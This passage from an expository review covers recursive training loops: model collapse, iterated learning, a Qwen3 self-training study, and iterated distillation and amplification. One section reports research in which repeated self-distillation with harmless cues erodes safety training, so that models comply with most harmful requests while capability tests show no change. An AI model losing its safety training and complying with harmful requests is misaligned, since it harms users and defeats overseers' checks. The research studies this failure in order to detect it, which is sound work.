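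**Truncated sampling.** Many systems use top-*p* sampling, which draws each token (a word or part of a word) from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.95, if two tokens have probabilities of 96% and 4%, the model always picks the first, and the second vanishes from the training data at once. Lowering the sampling temperature also makes likely tokens likelier, but more gradually. At a temperature of 0.8, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 98–2 after ten rounds of exact copying. Unlike sampling noise, both settings favour whatever is already common.

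### Model collapse and the dispute over its assumptions

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models that train on earlier models' outputs. Shumailov and others brought it to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. They described an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which its outputs barely resemble the original data. Future language models might collapse in this way as AI-written text spreads online.

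Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this threat has been overstated. They examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, ranging from any rise in error on real data to the appearance of outputs that the real data would never contain. Two research groups had disagreed about whether the same figure showed collapse. In the figure, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The groups disagreed because one counted any increase as collapse and the other counted only an increase without limit.

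The definitions can conflict even in a very simple loop. Suppose developers fit a normal distribution to *n* samples, draw *n* new samples from the fit, and repeat. The spread shrinks towards zero, but the expected squared error of the mean grows by *σ*²/*n* every round without limit, where *σ* is the original standard deviation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this error grows because the mean drifts, not because the tails are lost. In almost every run, the shrinking spread eventually stops the mean from moving. The average error across runs keeps growing only because of increasingly rare runs in which the spread became very large.

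Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that many prominent studies delete all the data after each round and train only on the latest model's outputs, whereas developers of large models keep adding both real and synthetic data. Schaeffer also co-wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the argument partly defends his own earlier work. But even when Shumailov and others trained a small language model on its own text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose but then settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. The later models did produce text that the first would never have written, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that losing rare cases is a real danger.

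*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of human data are not enough to prevent collapse and that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Model non-collapse* (2025), by contrast, proves that for distributions over a discrete set of outcomes, a lasting chance of drawing real samples prevents collapse in every accepted sense.

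These results partly answer different questions. A model's error can stay bounded and still never reach zero, because more data from a flawed mixture only gives a more precise estimate of that mixture. The type of model matters too. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that in diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, one source of error it calls truncation is enough to cause progressive drift, even with a fixed share of fresh data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulation also works only under some regularity conditions. A developer who keeps the original data has little reason to expect runaway collapse, but still has to check the rare cases.

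### Iterated learning and the pull of the prior

Cognitive scientists studied a similar loop, called iterated learning, before language models existed. Each person learns a language from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed learners who combine these examples with a prior, the probability they give each possible language before seeing any data. If each learner picks a language at random according to their updated probabilities, the distribution of languages converges to the prior, regardless of which language the first learner used.

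Suppose a learner's language is drawn from the prior, and the learner produces data from that language. The next learner sees the data and draws a language from the posterior. By definition, the new language and the data have the same joint distribution as the old language and the data, so the new language also follows the prior. The prior is therefore a stationary distribution, and it is the only one if every language can eventually lead to every other.

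Suppose there are two languages. A speaker of the first says "a" 90% of the time and otherwise "b", and a speaker of the second does the reverse. Every learner hears one word and starts with an 80% prior on the first language. On hearing "a", the learner picks the first language with probability 97%, and on hearing "b" with probability 31%. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, the chance that the current learner speaks the first is 37% after one round, 57% after two and 80% after ten. Hearing more words would slow this convergence but not change the limit.

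The limit depends on how learners choose a language. If they always pick the most likely one instead of drawing one at random, the chain in this example spends half its time in each language. With a 95% prior on the first language, they would choose it whatever they heard, and the second would die out in one round.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested the theory on chains of people, in which each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. As predicted, the chains converged to the learners' own biases, settling on increasing straight lines within a few rounds, whatever relationship the first person had seen. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the same procedure to language models, repeatedly feeding a model's answers back into its prompt to find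 out what it assumes.

A language model is not an ideal Bayesian learner, but training can still favour some patterns over others. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested this with two models of 7 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, they trained the original model afresh on about 50,000 passages from the previous round's model, so every learner started with the same biases. They scored how systematically a sentence's form reflected its meaning. The score rose to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Starting from artificially regular text gave a similar rise and fall, which suggests that the early rise was not just the removal of noise.

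Guo and colleagues then kept only 70% of the passages in each round. Choosing them at random did not prevent the decline, but keeping those that a larger model rated as most informative, consistent and easy to summarise prevented it. This supports a theory from research on human language that structure lasts only if speakers also need to be understood. But the standard runs used a temperature of 0.8 and top-*p* sampling, which narrow the outputs by themselves, so the models' biases may not explain all of the decline.

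### A loop that changed confidence more than accuracy

Sumit and colleagues looked for the causes of narrowing in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each round, the latest model answered 3,000 trivia questions once, with top-*p* sampling at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, and the researchers then trained it on its own answers for two passes. They ran five rounds with three random seeds and tested every version on 600 multiple-choice questions.

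Overall accuracy barely moved, from 0.573 to 0.567, but the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% between the first set and the fifth, from 0.293 to 0.117. The model also became overconfident. Sumit and colleagues corrected its confidence at the start, but with the same correction applied at the end, it overstated its accuracy by about five percentage points. Among the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 87% to 80%.

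To find the cause, they changed one part of the loop at a time.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-*p* sampling | 80% | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 86% | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-*p* sampling | 88% | 3 |
| One pass, top-*p* sampling | 94% | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100% | 1 |

The zero-gradient argument explains both causes. With top-*p* sampling, the training answers no longer come from the model's exact distribution. This effect reinforces itself, because a more confident model more often has one token above the 95% threshold, and the sampler then always picks that token. One token exceeded the threshold at 73% of steps at the start and 90% at the end. Repeated training on the same answers matters because the first pass makes each answer more likely. In the second pass, the answers are no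 longer fresh samples from the current model, so training moves it further towards the particular answers it happened to give.

The run in the table's third row has the same number of training steps as a single pass over all the answers but loses more entropy, so fewer training steps don't fully explain the benefit of a single pass. Combining a single pass with exact sampling confirms the prediction, but only one seed was tested. The model trained this way also became underconfident on the multiple-choice questions by about seven points, so stable entropy on one task does not mean that the whole model has stopped changing.

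Some common remedies distorted the model's confidence. Replacing half of each round's answers with reference answers left the model underconfident by 19 points. Keeping only the half it was most confident about made it overconfident by nearly five points, whereas keeping a random half left its confidence almost unchanged. The result for the confidence filter also comes from only one seed, but the theory predicts it, because the filter trains the model on its least varied answers. All these comparisons use one small model and short answers.

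### Harmless cues and progressive misalignment

In another form of self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt and extra context, such as a hint or feedback, while the student receives only the prompt and learns to match the teacher's predictions for each token. The zero-gradient argument no longer applies, because the extra context shifts the teacher's predictions away from the student's. Training can reach equilibrium only when the context makes no difference to the model's predictions.

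In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) tested whether a harmless cue could erode a model's safety training in this way. They used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher saw the same short cue every time, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". After every update, the new model became the teacher. They then measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety test.

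When the teacher wrote the training answers and the cue was "Excellent", compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B after only 120 updates, and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B after only 80. When the student wrote the answers, compliance reached 47% to 57% with the same cue and as much as 89% with the cue about owls. The models' scores on school mathematics and on following instructions did not fall, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change.

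Several controls help to isolate the cause:

- **The cue alone.** Adding either cue to the original model's prompts left compliance the same or lowered it.
- **A cue that asks for refusal.** With "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.
- **A frozen teacher.** When the original model remained the teacher throughout, compliance did not rise.
- **Ordinary training on the same answers.** Training the models directly on the original teacher's 20 safe answers slightly lowered compliance.

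The frozen-teacher result suggests that the recursion amplifies the shift. Suppose a cue multiplies the odds of some opening word by 1.1. With a frozen teacher, a word with a 1% probability rises to 1.1% and stops there. If the teacher changes with the student and the cue always has the same effect, the word reaches 75% after 60 rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that something like this happens in the first few tokens of an answer, where the models changed most and where earlier research found that safety training is concentrated. This would explain how a small shift grows, but not why it grows towards compliance when the cue did not initially encourage it.

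Harmful prompts were not essential either. The next table gives compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with the cue "Excellent" on other sets of prompts.

| Training prompts | Qwen3, teacher writes | Qwen3, student writes | Phi-4, teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
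| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |
| Only harmless, specially selected | 83% | 53% | 70% | 70% |

For the test in the last row, Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for harmless prompts whose updates would push the model towards the answers of another model they had already misaligned. Randomly chosen harmless prompts had not caused misalignment in early trials. The result proves that harmless prompts can cause misalignment, but not that a developer is likely to use such prompts by accident.

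They also replaced the fixed cue with comments from a friendly simulated user who accepted refusals. When the teacher wrote the answers, the user first stated a style preference, such as clear explanations, and compliance in Qwen3 14B rose to as much as 64%. When the student wrote the answers, the user praised each one afterwards, and compliance rose to as much as 55%. The user had to praise every answer, so once the model began to comply, it was praised for that too.

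Across six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, compliance increased more in larger models. It rose by 64 percentage points in the largest model and fell slightly in the smallest. Smaller models complied more often to begin with, which left them less room to rise. Larger models also respond more strongly to context, so a cue may shift their predictions further.

The headline figures come from the training stage with the highest misalignment on a separate set of test questions, so they show how bad the effect can get rather than a typical outcome. Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded models that gave nonsensical answers more than 5% of the time, as models eventually did with longer training. They tested two model families and do not know which properties of a cue matter. None of the runs was meant to make the model more capable, so it is still unclear whether self-distillation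 meant to improve capability would have the same effect.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews self-distillation for mathematical reasoning, where the teacher often sees the correct solution. One founding method freezes the teacher, while another updates it slowly to follow the student or blends it with the original model. Even with a frozen teacher, the student can lose the habits of hesitating and backtracking, which it still needs but a teacher that sees the answer does not. In one study the review cites, self-distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered its chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The self-distilled model had higher entropy than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning but found fewer different solutions, so entropy can be a poor measure of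 useful variety.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a loop of this kind that is meant to settle somewhere good. Iterated distillation and amplification alternates between two steps:

1. **Amplification.** A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to many copies of the current model. The person and the copies together can answer questions that neither could answer alone.
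2. **Distillation.** Developers train a new model to reproduce the combined system's answers quickly and without help. The new model then supplies the copies for the next round.

Similarly, in AlphaZero, search improves on the network's first choice of move, and training then teaches the network to make the better choice directly. In Christiano's scheme, the fixed point is a model that answers as the person would with unlimited access to copies of that model. The hope is that such a model would be far more capable than the person but still act on the person's values, because a person directs every round.

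One objection is that distillation is never exact, and each round builds on the previous round's errors. Suppose each round of distillation adds an error rate of 1%, and every question depends on five easier ones that must all be right. Each round's error rate is then roughly five times the previous round's plus 1%, so it rises from 1% to 6%, then to about 30%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected in 2018 that slightly misaligned copies might not combine into an aligned whole. A rare error in a model's values may also be harder to notice than a wrong answer.

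Christiano's main reply is that amplification can remove errors as well as spread them. If the person asks three copies of the model each easier question and takes the majority answer, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.03%, provided the copies err independently. In the example, the loop then settles at an error rate of about 1.2%. But if the error rate exceeds about 6%, majority voting no longer removes enough errors to keep the rate from growing. Christiano has argued that alignment might have a similar safe region, where a model that is close enough to wanting human oversight would help people find and correct its remaining faults.

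This reply is weak because copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so their errors are not independent, and a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that they all make. Christiano therefore also proposed searching for inputs on which a model fails and inspecting its internal workings. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly concludes that more attempts at step-by-step reasoning help only if some are useful and the system can recognise which, and that the remaining errors still accumulate over a long chain. It does not study repeated distillation. Christiano and colleagues tested the full loop in 2018, but on small algorithmic problems with a simple program in place of the person, so the objection about values remains largely untested.

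### Why these loops usually drift or freeze

A policy can cycle only if the best direction keeps changing, as in rock-paper-scissors, where playing paper more often makes scissors the better choice. A model trained to copy its own outputs exactly has no such feedback. With a finite sample, each answer's share may rise or fall in a given round, but its expected change is zero. Because the share also stays between 0 and 1, the martingale convergence theorem guarantees that it converges with probability one.

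The common departures from exact copying do not produce cycles either. A filter with a fixed score for every answer always favours the same answers, and truncation and low temperature always favour common answers. Fresh data and a learner's prior pull the model towards a fixed target. In iterated learning, individual learners may keep switching between languages, but in the long run each switch is as common as its reverse, so the switching has no preferred direction of rotation.

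In the exceptions, the training signal again reacts to what the model produces. If a judge compares the model's answers with one another and has cyclic preferences, the loop becomes a game again. A filter that overcorrects for whatever was common in the last round could make the model swing back and forth.

Cycles can also occur when a model repeatedly rewrites a text without any retraining. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, asked models to rephrase a sentence 50 times, each time from the previous version. When the model always chose the likeliest token, the text usually reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Always choosing the likeliest token gives the same output for the same input, so the sequence must eventually repeat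 if the number of possible texts is finite. Random sampling delayed the repetition, often beyond the 50 steps.

Asking a model to improve a text can make the text stop changing sooner. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each. At temperature zero, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after an average of 2.6 revisions. At the default temperature, 94% did, though some later changed slightly.
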